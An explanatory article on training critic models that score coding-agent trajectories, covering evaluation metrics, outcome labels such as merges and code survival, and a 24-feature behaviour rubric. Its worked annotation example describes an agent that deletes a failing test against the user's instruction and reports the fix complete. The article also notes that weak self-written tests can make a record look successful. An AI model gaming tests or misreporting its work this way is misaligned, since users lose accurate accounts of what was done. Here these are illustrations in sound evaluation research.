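# Training learned critics on behaviour rubrics as well as outcomes

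## Learned critics and the shortage of outcome labels

A learned critic is a model that reads the record of an AI agent's work and estimates how likely it is that the work succeeded. Researchers also call it a verifier, a reward model or a judge. Much of the research on critics concerns coding agents, which are language models with tools for editing files, running commands and searching a software project. A critic needs only the text of the record, so it can stand in for slower or more expensive checks. Automated tests require a working copy of the software and someone to write them, and human review takes a reviewer's time.

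That record, or trajectory, holds the user's request, the agent's messages, each action the agent took and the resulting output. The critic uses it to compute a number, usually between 0 and 1.

Developers put the number to three uses. They can run the agent several times on one task and keep the attempt with the highest score, a rule that *SWE-VERIFIER* (2026) writes as

$$\tau^* = \arg\max_{\tau_i \in \{\tau_1,\ldots,\tau_n\}} V(\tau_i),$$

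where the $\tau_i$ are the $n$ attempts and $V$ is the critic's score. They can also use the score to decide when to stop, accepting the first attempt that clears a threshold and otherwise sending the agent back to work. Finally, they can train agents with it. Some keep only the high-scored records as examples for the agent to imitate. Others use the score as the reward in reinforcement learning, a method that makes behaviour more frequent the more reward it earns.

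### From a request to a score

A sample script from OpenHands, the company behind an open-source coding agent of the same name, shows how a critic's score can prompt an agent to review its work. The user asks for a small Python tool that counts the lines, words and characters in a text file, with at least five tests. Some of the rules are easy to miss: "well-known" counts as one word, "3.14" counts as none, and an empty file must give zeros instead of an error. The agent writes the files, runs some commands and signals that it has finished. The software then sends the record of this work to the critic, which returns a probability of success. If that probability is below 70%, the software automatically asks the agent to review its work. This cycle can repeat up to three times.

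This critic also returns a probability for each of several specific problems. The user guide, OpenHands' *Critic (Experimental)*, shows a sample message with predicted success at 52% and "insufficient testing" at 82%. For the word counter, scores like these would suggest that the agent had built the tool without checking the awkward cases. The guide's default settings send the agent back if predicted success is below 60% or any one problem is above 75%. The model is small enough to score the work during a live session, in about a second according to OpenHands' *Learning to Verify AI-Generated Code* (2026).

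The critic receives the output of whatever tests the agent chose to run, but does not run the word counter itself. An agent that writes weak tests and passes them can therefore leave a record that looks like success. The critic's score is a prediction, and developers need ways to measure how accurate it is.

### AUC, Best@K and the mixed-outcome subset

AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen success scores above a randomly chosen failure. Suppose two successes score 0.9 and 0.4, and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2. The success has the higher score in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scoring gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means the critic tends to score failures above successes.

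Best@K is the share of tasks solved when the critic picks the highest-scored of K attempts. If the top-scored of eight attempts is correct on 60 of 100 tasks, Best@8 is 60%. The baseline is Random@K, the share expected from picking an attempt at random. If two of eight attempts at a task succeed, a random pick is right 25% of the time, and Random@8 is the average of these rates over all tasks. The ceiling is Pass@K, the share of tasks on which at least one of the K attempts succeeds, because the critic can only choose among those attempts.

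On many tasks the choice of attempt makes no difference, because all the attempts succeed or all of them fail. The mixed-outcome subset keeps only tasks with at least one success and one failure. If an agent always solves 50 of 100 tasks, never solves 20 and sometimes solves 30, a critic that beats random choice by 10 points on those 30 solves three more tasks, a gain of 3 points on the full set. Gains on the mixed-outcome subset are therefore larger than the gains a user would see across all tasks.

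Critics that are about equally good at selecting attempts can differ in how well they work as rewards in reinforcement learning. *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) compared two critics that improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but whose AUC differed by 0.095. As a reward, the critic with the higher AUC supported steady improvement, while the other made training collapse. Selection depends only on which attempt scores highest, but reinforcement learning uses every score, including those of near misses. It also needs calibrated scores, meaning that about 90% of the attempts scored 0.9 should succeed.

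### Critics that learned from outcomes alone

Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) trained an early and influential critic for school mathematics in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*. They sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from a language model, marked each one right or wrong by its final answer, and trained a second model to predict the mark. Given a new problem, this verifier ranked 100 new solutions and returned the top one. This improved results about as much as making the language model thirty times bigger.

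Some solutions reached the right answer by faulty reasoning and were still labelled correct, a flaw that recurs in later work. The verifier also gave no benefit when there were few training problems. Cobbe and colleagues attributed this to overfitting, with the model fitting the correct answers faster than it learned what sound reasoning has in common. They found that a verifier that also kept learning to predict the text of the solutions did better than one that learned only the right-or-wrong labels, although the extra task used no labels for behaviour.

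*Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang et al., 2024) applied the approach to coding agents. SWE-Gym is a collection of 2,438 Python tasks, each with tests, drawn from real pull requests (proposed code changes). Pan and colleagues collected 1,318 trajectories that passed the tests and 1,318 that failed, and trained a language model as a verifier to answer YES to the first group and NO to the second. Its score for a trajectory is the probability of YES divided by the combined probability of YES and NO. They tested the verifier on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 tasks from real software projects. A single attempt solved 20.6% of the tasks. With eight attempts per task, the one the verifier scored highest was correct on 29.8% (Best@8), and at least one was correct on 37.8% (Pass@8). The verifier therefore achieved roughly half of the improvement that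 a perfect choice among the eight attempts would have given.

OpenHands released a critic of its own in April 2025, which Wang (2025), in *SOTA on SWE-Bench Verified with Inference-Time Scaling and Critic Model*, describes. It spread the test result back over the steps of the trajectory. The last step received 1 if all tests passed and 0 if they did not, and each earlier step received 0.99 times the value of the step after it:

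$$r_t = \gamma\, r_{t+1}, \qquad \gamma = 0.99.$$

With five attempts per task, the critic raised the agent's result on SWE-bench Verified from 60.6% to 66.4%. Every step had a label, but all the labels in a run came from one test result. In a successful run, the target was about 0.61 fifty steps before the end. In a failed run, the step that introduced the bug and the sensible steps before it all received zero.

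These critics learned to recognise success from outcomes alone, and newer ones still rely on them. Shum and colleagues trained theirs on test results from up to 100,000 examples. *SWE-Critix* (2026) describes a verifier that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. For 91.3% of its training data, the only training signal is a reward of +1 when the verdict matches the tests and −1 when it does not.

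Training a critic on outcomes alone requires many labels. In the experiments of Shum and colleagues, critics with more than 20,000 training examples generally chose better solutions when they had more attempts to choose from. Critics with fewer than 5,000 sometimes chose worse ones, because each additional attempt was another chance for a wrong solution to receive an abnormally high score. Developers with a stock of tasks and tests can generate 20,000 labelled attempts, but they usually cannot get that many from the agent's real users.

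### Why outcomes teach little in ordinary use

Users seldom rate an agent's work. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of the OpenHands agent to rate each piece of work on a five-star scale right after it was done. Across more than 36,000 sessions and 15,000 users, people rated about 5% of interactions, which produced 1,747 labelled trajectories. The rated sessions contained more user messages than the unrated ones, so they were not quite typical.

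Developers can instead use an outcome proxy, an observable event that stands in for success, such as the merging of a pull request. Proxies take time to arrive, and negative ones take longer than positive ones. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026), a study of performance fixes by coding agents, reports a median of 1.2 hours to a merge and 24.3 hours to a rejection, with 26% of rejections taking over a week. A developer who gathered labels one day after submission would have more than three quarters of the merges but only about half of the rejections, so the critic's training data would overrepresent merges.

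The proxies are also noisy. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) examined why 353 pull requests from coding agents were rejected. Only 35.7% showed a clear failure by the agent, such as failing tests. Another 31.2% were closed for workflow reasons, such as duplicating other work or going stale, and 33.1% showed no reason. A critic that learns to equate rejection with failure would therefore have evidence for doing so in little more than a third of these cases. Merges are misleading less often, but 15.4% of the 364 merged pull requests had first needed a reviewer's feedback or the reviewer's own corrections.

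Test results are cleaner, but they measure something narrower than success in use. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that maintainers would decline to merge roughly half of the test-passing SWE-bench Verified solutions written by agents from mid-2024 to late 2025. The agents had no chance to revise their work after feedback, as a human contributor would. Tests can also reject valid solutions. OpenAI notes that tests from pull requests can be too strict, because their writers meant them to check only one particular change.

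Even a correct label leaves out the reason for the outcome. An agent whose work is labelled "failed" may have misread the request, skipped the tests or broken something elsewhere in the project. Reviewers' comments could supply the reason, but reviewers often don't give one. In *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected*, Nakashima, Ishimoto and colleagues (2026) found no clear feedback in 67.9% of 654 rejected pull requests. That is about twice the share of unexplained rejections that Peralta and colleagues found, probably in part because Peralta's team had first removed pull requests without any human comment. Reviewers also left no explanation for 62.4% of the rejected human pull requests in Nakashima and Ishimoto's sample.

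### The rubric as a training target

Rubric supervision is meant to get more training signal from the same records. Developers define a fixed list of behaviours, and a large language model, the annotator, marks each one as present or absent in every record. The critic then learns to predict these marks, as well as the outcome where it is known.

The main study of the method is *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Xingyao Wang, who built the April 2025 critic, worked on it with Valerie Chen, Heng Ji and Graham Neubig. The study used 151,837 segments from real use of OpenHands. A segment covers the work from a user's request to the agent's signal that it has finished. About 6% of segments had a label for whether the pull request was merged, and about 4% had one for code survival, the share of the segment's lines that remained in the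 final merged change. The training set had 4,266 segments with a survival label, fewer than the 5,000 examples below which Shum and colleagues had seen selection go wrong, though the two studies used different kinds of label. The rubric of 24 features, including insufficient testing and misunderstood intention, supplied labels for all the segments. The study compares critics trained on outcomes alone with critics trained on both outcomes and rubric labels. Wang and Neubig work at OpenHands, which offers the critic to its customers.

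A trajectory can run to tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words), so a single label of success or failure gives the critic little help in finding the few passages that mattered. A label for "insufficient testing" narrows the search. If skipped tests often go with failure, a critic that learns to detect them also learns something about success, even from trajectories whose outcome is unknown. However, the annotating model may mislabel trajectories, and an agent that skips tests may still write correct code. The critic would then learn to imitate another model's opinions about matters that do not affect the result.

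Chen and colleagues had already used behavioural features to predict users' ratings. They identified 15 features of each session, including insufficient testing and the user's mood, and fed them to simple statistical models. This worked better than giving the full record to a large language model and asking for a judgement, but someone had to extract the features from every new session before the model could score it. The rubric-supervised critic outputs behavioural features instead of taking them as inputs, so the annotator is needed only until training ends, and whoever uses the finished critic supplies only the record.

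The word "rubric" more often refers to a checklist that someone applies directly. Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents*, had an agent explore the software project and write a new checklist for each task. A language model acting as judge then marked a proposed change against every item. The score is the weighted share of items met,

$$S = \frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

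where $s_i$ is 1 if the change meets item $i$ and 0 if it does not, and the weight $w_i$ runs from 1 to 3. A change that meets the items of weight 3 and 2 and misses one of weight 1 scores 5/6, or 0.83. The method selects well: with 16 attempts by the model Qwen3-32B, it solved 40.6% of SWE-bench Verified, against 22.6% for random choice and a ceiling of 51.4%. Its cost comes at scoring time, because every new task needs its own checklist and every attempt needs a judge to go through it.

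*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses checklists to reward the model being trained. Each medical or scientific question came with a checklist of 7 to 20 items. In one version, a judge decided which items an answer met, and the reward was the same kind of weighted share as in the formula above. In another, the judge saw the whole checklist and gave a single rating. This method trains the model that produces the answers, whereas rubric supervision trains the model that evaluates the work.

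Gunjal and colleagues also tried one fixed list of general criteria for all questions, and it did worse than checklists written for each question because it missed what the particular question required. This is not necessarily a bad sign for Wang and colleagues' method, which also uses a fixed list, because they use it as a training target rather than a reward. When the list is the reward, it defines what counts as good, and any quality it omits goes unrewarded. When the list is a training target, the critic is also trained on the outcome label, which still defines success. The critic then learns less if the list has a gap, but it isn't trained to treat the missing quality as worthless.

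## Dividing agent records into segments and attaching outcome labels

A conversation with a coding agent often includes several tasks. Suppose the user who asked for the word counter finds that the finished tool counts "well-known" as two words. The user complains, the agent rewrites the counting function, and the user then asks for a help message. The result goes into a pull request, which a maintainer merges. If the whole conversation gets one label based on the merge, a critic trained on it would learn that both the buggy first attempt and the rewrite were good.

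Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, describe the same problem in training customer-service agents. A single reward at the end gives equal credit to a useful question, a mistake and the later repair. They added a second reward for each stretch of work between two user messages: +1 if the user's next message showed progress, such as confirming a proposal, −1 if it showed friction, such as a challenge, and 0 if it was vague. Average success on nine sets of tasks rose from 34.7% to 40.6% for a model with 8 billion parameters, and from 42.5% to 52.7% for one with 14 billion. The users were simulated, and the largest gains came on telecom tasks. In a single run with the smaller model, moving each reaction one stretch away from the work it followed removed the gain, so this kind of feedback seems to help only when it is attached to the right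 stretch.

### Cutting a conversation into segments

Wang and colleagues attach labels to segments instead. The agent signals the end of its work by calling a tool named "finish", so a segment has the form

$$u \to a_1 \to o_1 \to a_2 \to o_2 \to \cdots \to \text{finish},$$

where $u$ is the user's message, each $a$ is an action by the agent and each $o$ is the resulting output.

The next user message starts the next segment, so the word-counter conversation has three segments. A benchmark task usually has one, because the agent receives a single request and works alone to the end. Its test result applies directly to that segment. The OpenHands conversations average about four segments each.

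Developers have to recover these segments from raw logs. OpenHands stores a timestamped record of every call to the language model, including the text the model received and produced. Normally each call repeats the earlier messages and adds the latest ones. Wang and colleagues sort the calls by time and start a new segment where the earlier messages stop matching, which indicates a context reset. OpenHands' *Context Condenser* explains that such resets happen when a conversation passes a set length and a language model replaces the older messages with a summary. A change in the agent's tools, for example after a version upgrade, also starts a new segment. The finish call marks the end of a segment, or, in the rare cases where records of tool use are missing, a final message with no further tool calls does.

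These rules do not always match the user's idea of a task. A context reset depends on length, so it can split one long task in two, and the second part then opens with a summary instead of the full exchange. Users also interrupt the agent, and an interrupted attempt has no finish call of its own. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from open-source developers who had chosen to publish their logs, and found that users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns.

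### From pull request to commits to segments

The outcome applies to a pull request, which may combine work from several conversations and from people. A pull request consists of commits, which are saved sets of changes, each with a 40-character identifier. Wang and colleagues link the pull request to segments by tracing its commits back to the segments that produced them.

The evidence comes from the output of the agent's commands. When the version-control program git creates a commit, it prints a confirmation with a shortened identifier and the number of changed files. Wang and colleagues search for these confirmations, for the message git prints after one kind of merge, and for commits that name OpenHands as co-author. They then look for the identifier in the pull request's list of commits, accepting a match on all 40 characters or on the first seven or more. They don't count a bare mention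 of an identifier, since an agent may print old commits while reading a project's history.

A segment gets no survival label if the evidence is ambiguous. This can discard a lot of training data, but a wrong label would teach the critic to credit or blame the wrong work. In SWE-chat, one session can span several commits and several sessions can contribute to one commit. Baumann and colleagues could unambiguously match only 47.7% of sessions to committed lines.

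Even when the evidence of an outcome is clear, the label can end up on the wrong segment. Git's confirmation appears in the segment where the agent ran the commit command, but the agent may have written the code in an earlier one. If the user had checked the word counter and then typed "commit this", the commit would belong to a segment in which the agent wrote no code. This could happen often. In Wang and colleagues' analysis of segments with outcome labels, users followed 2,359 of them with a request to commit, push, merge or take a similar step.

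### Merge labels and code survival

Every segment linked to a pull request inherits its merge label. All three word-counter segments would therefore count as successes, and all three would count as failures if the maintainer had closed the pull request as a duplicate. Code survival gives each segment its own score:

$$\text{survival} = \frac{\sum_c k_c}{\sum_c n_c}.$$

The sums run over the commits traced to the segment. Commit $c$ added or modified $n_c$ lines, of which $k_c$ survive. A line survives if the final merged change contains the same text, in the same file, with the same type of change.

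Suppose the first word-counter segment produced two commits. The final change keeps 30 of the 40 lines in one of them, and none of the 10 lines in the other, which held the faulty counting function. Survival is then

$$\frac{30 + 0}{40 + 10} = 0.6.$$

The formula pools lines across commits, so larger commits count for more. Averaging the two commits' survival rates, 75% and 0%, would instead give 0.375. The segment that rewrote the function gets a separate score, which is 1 if all its lines remain. Survival can therefore distinguish the faulty attempt from the repair, which the merge label cannot do. But survival measures how much text remained, not how serious the fault was, so the score doesn't reflect that the ten lost lines contained the function the whole tool depended on.

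Wang and colleagues define survival by the final merged change, but do not say whether or how they label segments whose pull request closed without a merge. If those segments have no survival label, training a critic on survival leaves out the real-world outcomes of rejected work.

Other developers use similar measures. Cursor's *Real-time RL for Composer* describes a coding model trained on live use. It reports that agent edits that persist in the codebase rose by 2.28% and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

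### Three ways to turn survival into a target

Critics usually learn from labels of success or failure, but survival is a fraction, so Wang and colleagues tried three ways of training on it. BCE-floor counts a segment as a success only if its survival is exactly 1, while BCE-round requires only that it be at least 0.5. Both use binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the critic gives less probability to the correct label. The third, MSE (mean squared error), trains the critic to predict the fraction itself.

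| Survival | BCE-floor target | BCE-round target | MSE target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.98 | 0 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

If the critic gives the word-counter segment a score of 0.7, the penalty is $-\ln(0.3) \approx 1.20$ under BCE-floor, $-\ln(0.7) \approx 0.36$ under BCE-round and $(0.7 - 0.6)^2 = 0.01$ under MSE. Training would push the score towards 0 under BCE-floor, 1 under BCE-round and 0.6 under MSE.

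BCE-floor counts a segment that loses one line in fifty as a failure, just like one that loses everything. Wang and colleagues found that 3,673 segments, more than two thirds of those with a survival label, had a survival of exactly 1 and so pass. The three targets therefore differ on fewer than 1,700 segments. Even so, BCE-floor later gave the best selection of attempts, and MSE did worse than picking at random.

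### What the two proxies miss

A merge label can credit the agent with other people's work. *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026) audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to coding agents. The agent had made all the substantive changes in 67.1% of them. In 21.8% a person had made some of the changes, and in 6.2% a person had made them all.

How often a rejection reflects an agent's failure also varies by agent. Peralta and colleagues found that a clear agent failure caused 47.8% of the rejections of pull requests from OpenAI Codex, but only 24.2% of those from Devin, another coding agent. A developer who pooled records from several agents would therefore mix labels of different reliability.

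Survival can penalise correct code that someone reworks before the merge. A correct function counts as lost if a reviewer moves it to another file, and so does any line in which someone renames a variable. Baumann and colleagues checked 100 deletions of agent-written code for this kind of error. In 92 cases the code did not reappear in the commit in any form, in four it reappeared with few changes, and in four the committed code was somewhat similar. This suggests that the error is modest for deletions made before the commit. It could be larger for the losses Wang and colleagues measure, which occur between the commit and the merge, when reviewers may ask for tidying.

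Bad code that nobody reads does well on both proxies. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) found no recorded review for 61% of 33,596 agent pull requests, and only about 16% had a review by a person. Some of the unreviewed pull requests were never merged, and a developer can read code without leaving a record. In projects where the sample also included pull requests written by people, 29% of agent pull requests had no review. Independent checks are still less common for agents' work than for people's. *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026) reports that submitters merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests themselves, compared with 57.6% of human ones.

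High survival may therefore reflect a lack of scrutiny. In SWE-chat, users committed 65.0% of the lines the agent produced when the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, and 55.9% when users and the agent shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues note that the higher figure could come from better work by the agent or from less careful users.

Wang and colleagues stop counting at the merge, so a bug that appears a month later does not lower the score. A longer window would catch some of these bugs but also penalise code that developers changed for other reasons. Rahman and colleagues classified 35.6% of the commits that later modified merged agent code as bug fixes and 38.3% as improvements or new features.

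The result of a longer window would also depend on how developers measured it. In a follow-up study, *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) varied how they tracked lines, which files they included and whether they counted lines, blocks of lines or pull requests. Depending on these choices, Devin's code lasted either longer or less long than human code, although few of the differences were statistically significant once the analysis allowed for lines in the same project changing together.

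Neither proxy covers work that never leads to a pull request, and survival also requires a commit. *UserSWE* (2026) draws on 20,859 sessions with a commercial coding assistant, and about 35% of them involved no code change. In a quarter of SWE-chat sessions, people wrote all the committed code themselves and used the agent for other things, such as debugging. The most common specific request was for help understanding existing code. An agent that correctly explains the cause of a bug may have done exactly what the user wanted, but its segment gets no survival label.

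### Whether the labelled segments are typical

Few of the OpenHands segments have an outcome label. Wang and colleagues kept some of these for testing and trained on the rest of the data:

| | Training | Held-out test | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 37,855 | 386 | 38,241 |
| Segments | 150,290 | 1,547 | 151,837 |
| Segments with a survival label | 4,266 | 1,083 | 5,349 (4%) |
| Segments with a merge label | 8,203 | 1,547 | 9,750 (6%) |

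Wang and colleagues added 4,238 benchmark trajectories from SWE-Gym, each with a test result, to the training data. So when the critic trains on survival, about half of its outcome labels come from benchmark tasks.

Segments were labelled only if someone took the work as far as a pull request, and a survival label also required clear evidence of a commit, so the labelled segments are not a random sample of real use. Questions, experiments and abandoned attempts are likely to be missing. If users tend to abandon work because it failed, the labelled segments will look more successful than the rest. Baumann and colleagues calculated how large this bias could be in their own data, which also miss sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely. A language model rated the recorded sessions at 73.2 out of 100 on average. If the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and all deserved zero,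 the true average would be 58.6.

The held-out test set has the same gap, because every segment in it belongs to a pull request. Results on it show how well a critic judges work that reached a pull request, but a critic in a live session also has to score work that never will. Wang and colleagues could check part of the difference with their rubric labels, which cover segments with and without outcomes, but they do not report this comparison. If misread requests were much more common among the segments without outcomes, for example, the segments with outcomes would not represent the rest well.

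## Writing the behaviour rubric, labelling with it and checking the labels

Rubric labels can cover sessions that outcome labels miss, such as questions and abandoned attempts, because the annotator needs only the session record. What a critic learns from these labels depends on which behaviours the rubric lists and how accurately the annotator marks each one.

Wang and colleagues wrote their list with help from language models. They randomly sampled OpenHands conversations and SWE-Gym trajectories, and asked OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 for patterns of behaviour that separated successful sessions from unsuccessful ones. Experts then reviewed the suggestions, merging those that overlapped, splitting those that were too broad, and rewording definitions so that an annotator could apply them consistently, until the list stopped changing at 24 features.

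### The 24 features

Thirteen features describe the agent's behaviour, nine describe the user's reply, and two describe technical failures. All are yes-or-no questions except the user's overall sentiment, which can be positive, negative or neutral.

| Group | Feature | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | Misunderstood intention | Got the user's goal wrong |
| Agent | Did not follow instruction | Ignored an explicit instruction |
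| Agent | Insufficient analysis | Did not look at relevant existing code or documents |
| Agent | Insufficient clarification | Acted on an ambiguous request without asking |
| Agent | Improper tool use or setup | Misused a tool or had the wrong setup |
| Agent | Loop behaviour | Repeated the same failed action three or more times |
| Agent | Insufficient testing | Skipped reasonable checks |
| Agent | Insufficient debugging | Did not investigate a failure it had seen |
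| Agent | Incomplete implementation | Delivered unfinished or non-working code |
| Agent | File management errors | Put files in the wrong place, overwrote them or left unneeded ones |
| Agent | Scope creep | Added features nobody had requested |
| Agent | Risky actions or permission | Took a risky step without approval |
| Agent | Other agent issue | Any other fault of the agent |
| User | Overall sentiment | Positive, negative or neutral |
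| User | Clarification or restatement | Explains or repeats what they meant |
| User | Correction | Fixes a detail of the work |
| User | Direction change | Adds a requirement or redirects the plan |
| User | Version-control request | Asks the agent to commit, push or merge |
| User | Progress or scope concern | Complains of slowness or excess |
| User | Frustration or complaint | Shows annoyance |
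| User | Removal or reversion request | Asks the agent to delete or undo work |
| User | Other user issue | Any other concern |
| Technical | External infrastructure issue | A failure outside the agent's control |
| Technical | Agent-caused infrastructure issue | A failure that the agent's earlier actions caused |

Several of these are easy to confuse, so the annotator's instructions include rules for telling them apart. An agent that skips a reasonable check shows insufficient testing, while one that sees a test fail and moves on shows insufficient debugging. Rebuilding a function that already exists in the project is insufficient analysis, and guessing what an unclear request means is insufficient clarification. A user who asks for descending order instead of ascending is making a correction, since the agent had the right goal but got a detail wrong. An agent that rewrites a text when the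 user wanted a summary has misunderstood the intention. If a program can't start because the agent left an old server running on the same port, the annotator attributes the technical failure to the agent.

Four of the user features normally exclude one another: direction change, version-control request, clarification and correction. If a message could fit more than one, the annotator marks the first that applies, in the order listed here, and marks two only when separate parts of the message clearly call for them.

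All thirteen agent features describe faults. An agent that tests its work thoroughly gets the same "false" label for insufficient testing as one that made a trivial edit and had nothing to test. The critic's only training labels for good work are therefore the absence of faults and, sometimes, a pleased user.

The released model's outputs differ slightly from the published list. The OpenHands model card lists 25 rubric outputs and one for success. The annotation form also includes a question about when the user replied, which may be the 25th output.

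### Rubrics chosen with labelled data

Wang and colleagues left the final choice of features to experts, whereas Biyani, Bajpai and colleagues (2024), in *RUBICON*, based it on labelled conversations. They collected 100 conversations between programmers and a debugging assistant, and two of the researchers labelled each one as helpful or unhelpful. In a trial on 20 conversations, the two had agreed on 17. GPT-4 then read half of the 100, gave reasons why each had gone well or badly, and turned the reasons into a large pool of statements, such as "the assistant repeats the same diagnostic steps". A selection procedure built the final rubric by repeatedly adding the statement that most improved the separation of good conversations from bad.

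On the other 50 conversations, good ones scored 27.4 points above bad ones on average. The gap was 11.3 points with a rubric that an engineer had adapted by hand from an earlier list. But both rubrics classified 76% of the conversations correctly, so the wider gap did not mean fewer mistakes.

Sanders, Weir and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling*, built much longer lists. They gave a language model wrong solutions from one field, such as chemical engineering, along with the correct answers when available, and asked it what had gone wrong. The resulting lists had about 250 specific errors per field. A judge then compared new solutions with the relevant part of the list and rejected any that matched even one error. It caught more wrong solutions than a judge without the list, but it also rejected more correct ones, because a solution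 can contain a mistake and still reach the correct answer.

Both methods need outcomes before anyone can write the list, and developers lack them in ordinary use. A list of 250 errors would also suit a trained critic poorly. A judge can apply an item after reading its description, but a critic learns each item from examples, and many narrow errors would have very few. The 24 broad features used by Wang and colleagues avoid this problem, but no step in writing the list required a feature to track success, so Wang and colleagues had to check for that afterwards.

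### How the annotator fills in the form

The annotator is o3, set to high reasoning effort. It receives one segment and the user's reply, if the user replied after the agent finished. For segments without a reply, the form omits the questions about the reply.

The form has fixed fields, so software can read the answers directly. In OpenHands' *Critic Rubrics*, the published code for this step, each yes-or-no feature has a "detected" field for true or false and a "rationale" field for the evidence. Wang and colleagues tell the annotator to mark a feature true only if it can point to specific evidence, preferably a quotation of no more than 25 words. The annotator must not speculate and must answer false when unsure.

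This last rule makes a "true" label more trustworthy and a "false" label less so. A segment with a suspected but unproven fault is labelled "false", just like a segment with no sign of the fault, and the critic is trained on both as if the fault were absent.

Wang and colleagues also withhold the outcome from the annotator, including whether a maintainer merged the pull request and how much code survived. This guards against leakage, which happens when information about the answer reaches a step that should work without it. If the annotator were given a rejection, it could search the record for faults to explain it, and the labels would then match the outcomes even if the faults had nothing to do with them.

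Suppose the user of the word counter asks the agent to count "well-known" as one word and to leave the existing tests alone. The agent rewrites the counting function and runs the tests. One fails because the tool now counts "3.14" as a word. The agent deletes that test and says the fix is complete. The user replies, "I said to leave the tests alone. Put back the one you deleted."

A completed form could look like this:

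| Feature | Mark | Rationale |
|---|---|---|
| Did not follow instruction | True | The user wrote "leave the existing tests alone"; the agent deleted one |
| Insufficient debugging | True | The "3.14" test failed and the agent removed it without finding the cause |
| Clarification or restatement | True | "I said to leave the tests alone" |
| Removal or reversion request | True | "Put back the one you deleted" |
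| Frustration or complaint | True | "I said to" shows irritation |
| Overall sentiment | Negative | The whole reply is a complaint |
| The other 18 features | False | No specific evidence |

Some of the 18 are close calls. Insufficient testing is false because the agent ran the tests but responded to them wrongly. The reply also corrects the agent's work, but clarification comes before correction in the order of preference. Risky actions is harder to label because the instructions give deleting an existing file as an example, and the agent deleted only part of one. The rule for doubtful cases therefore favours false. Another annotator could reasonably mark incomplete implementation as true, since the tool now gets "3.14" wrong.

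### Labels that use the user's next message

The critic scores a segment when the agent finishes, before the user has replied. In the example, the sentiment and three of the features marked true come from the reply, so they are hindsight labels, which rely on information the critic will not have when it scores. To predict a reversion request, the critic has to find signs in the agent's work that the user will want it undone. Hindsight labels can still be useful for training, as long as the critic's input excludes the reply.

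The user's reply can also affect the labels for the agent's behaviour, because the annotator sees it while filling in the whole form. If the user writes "that's not what I meant", the annotator has evidence of a misunderstanding that the record alone might not contain. In the instructions' example of insufficient clarification, the agent guesses at unclear requirements and "is corrected later", so the example includes the reply. Among the segments with outcomes, the annotator marked insufficient clarification 1,000 times in OpenHands conversations, 13 times in SWE-Gym and once in SWE-bench. The benchmarks have no user to reply, which may explain the difference, but their requests may also be clearer.

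The user's reply can hint at the outcome even when the outcome itself is withheld. A user who writes "delete the new script" is about to lower the code's survival, and a user who asks the agent to merge a pull request is about to produce a merge. The follow-up features are a weaker test of whether the rubric captures quality because some of them record steps toward the outcome.

### Comparing the labels with outcomes

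To test the features, Wang and colleagues compared the success rate of segments that showed a feature with the rate of those that did not:

$$\Delta = P(\text{success} \mid \text{detected}) - P(\text{success} \mid \text{not detected}).$$

If 50% of segments with insufficient testing succeed and 75% of the others do, $\Delta$ is −25 percentage points. A fault should have a negative $\Delta$, but $\Delta$ measures only association. Hard tasks could lead to both more skipped tests and more failures, without the skipped tests causing the failures.

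A large difference can also arise by chance, so they applied Fisher's exact test to each feature. Suppose $a$ of the segments with the feature succeeded and $b$ failed, while $c$ of the segments without it succeeded and $d$ failed. If the feature had no connection with success, the probability of exactly this split, given the same totals, would be

$$p = \frac{\binom{a+b}{a}\binom{c+d}{c}}{\binom{a+b+c+d}{a+c}}.$$

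The test adds up this probability over the observed split and every split that is no more likely. With one success in four segments with the feature and three in four without it, $\Delta$ is −50 points. The test gives 34/70, or about 0.49, so chance would produce a gap at least this unusual nearly half the time.

Testing 23 features at the usual 5% level would produce about one false finding on average even if none of them mattered. Wang and colleagues therefore applied the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the features that pass. The table below gives the effects in percentage points, with an asterisk marking those that passed at 5%.

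| Feature | OpenHands users | SWE-bench | SWE-Gym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incomplete implementation | +1 | −21* | −21* |
| Insufficient testing | −1 | −21* | −14* |
| Insufficient debugging | +2 | −18* | −15* |
| Insufficient analysis | −4* | −15* | −15* |
| Misunderstood intention | −5* | −25* | −16* |
| Loop behaviour | +6* | −20* | −19* |
| Did not follow instruction | −1 | −4 | −6* |
| Scope creep | +4* | −2 | −5* |
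| File management errors | +6* | −2 | −3 |
| Risky actions or permission | +5* | +19 | 0 |
| Version-control request | +3* | – | – |
| Correction | −3 | – | – |
| Frustration or complaint | +1 | – | – |
| Removal or reversion request | −13* | – | – |

On the benchmarks, attempts with the main coding faults succeed clearly less often. The SWE-Gym column is not fully independent evidence, because the models that proposed the features were given SWE-Gym trajectories. SWE-bench was not used to write the feature list, and the effects there are at least as large for most of these faults.

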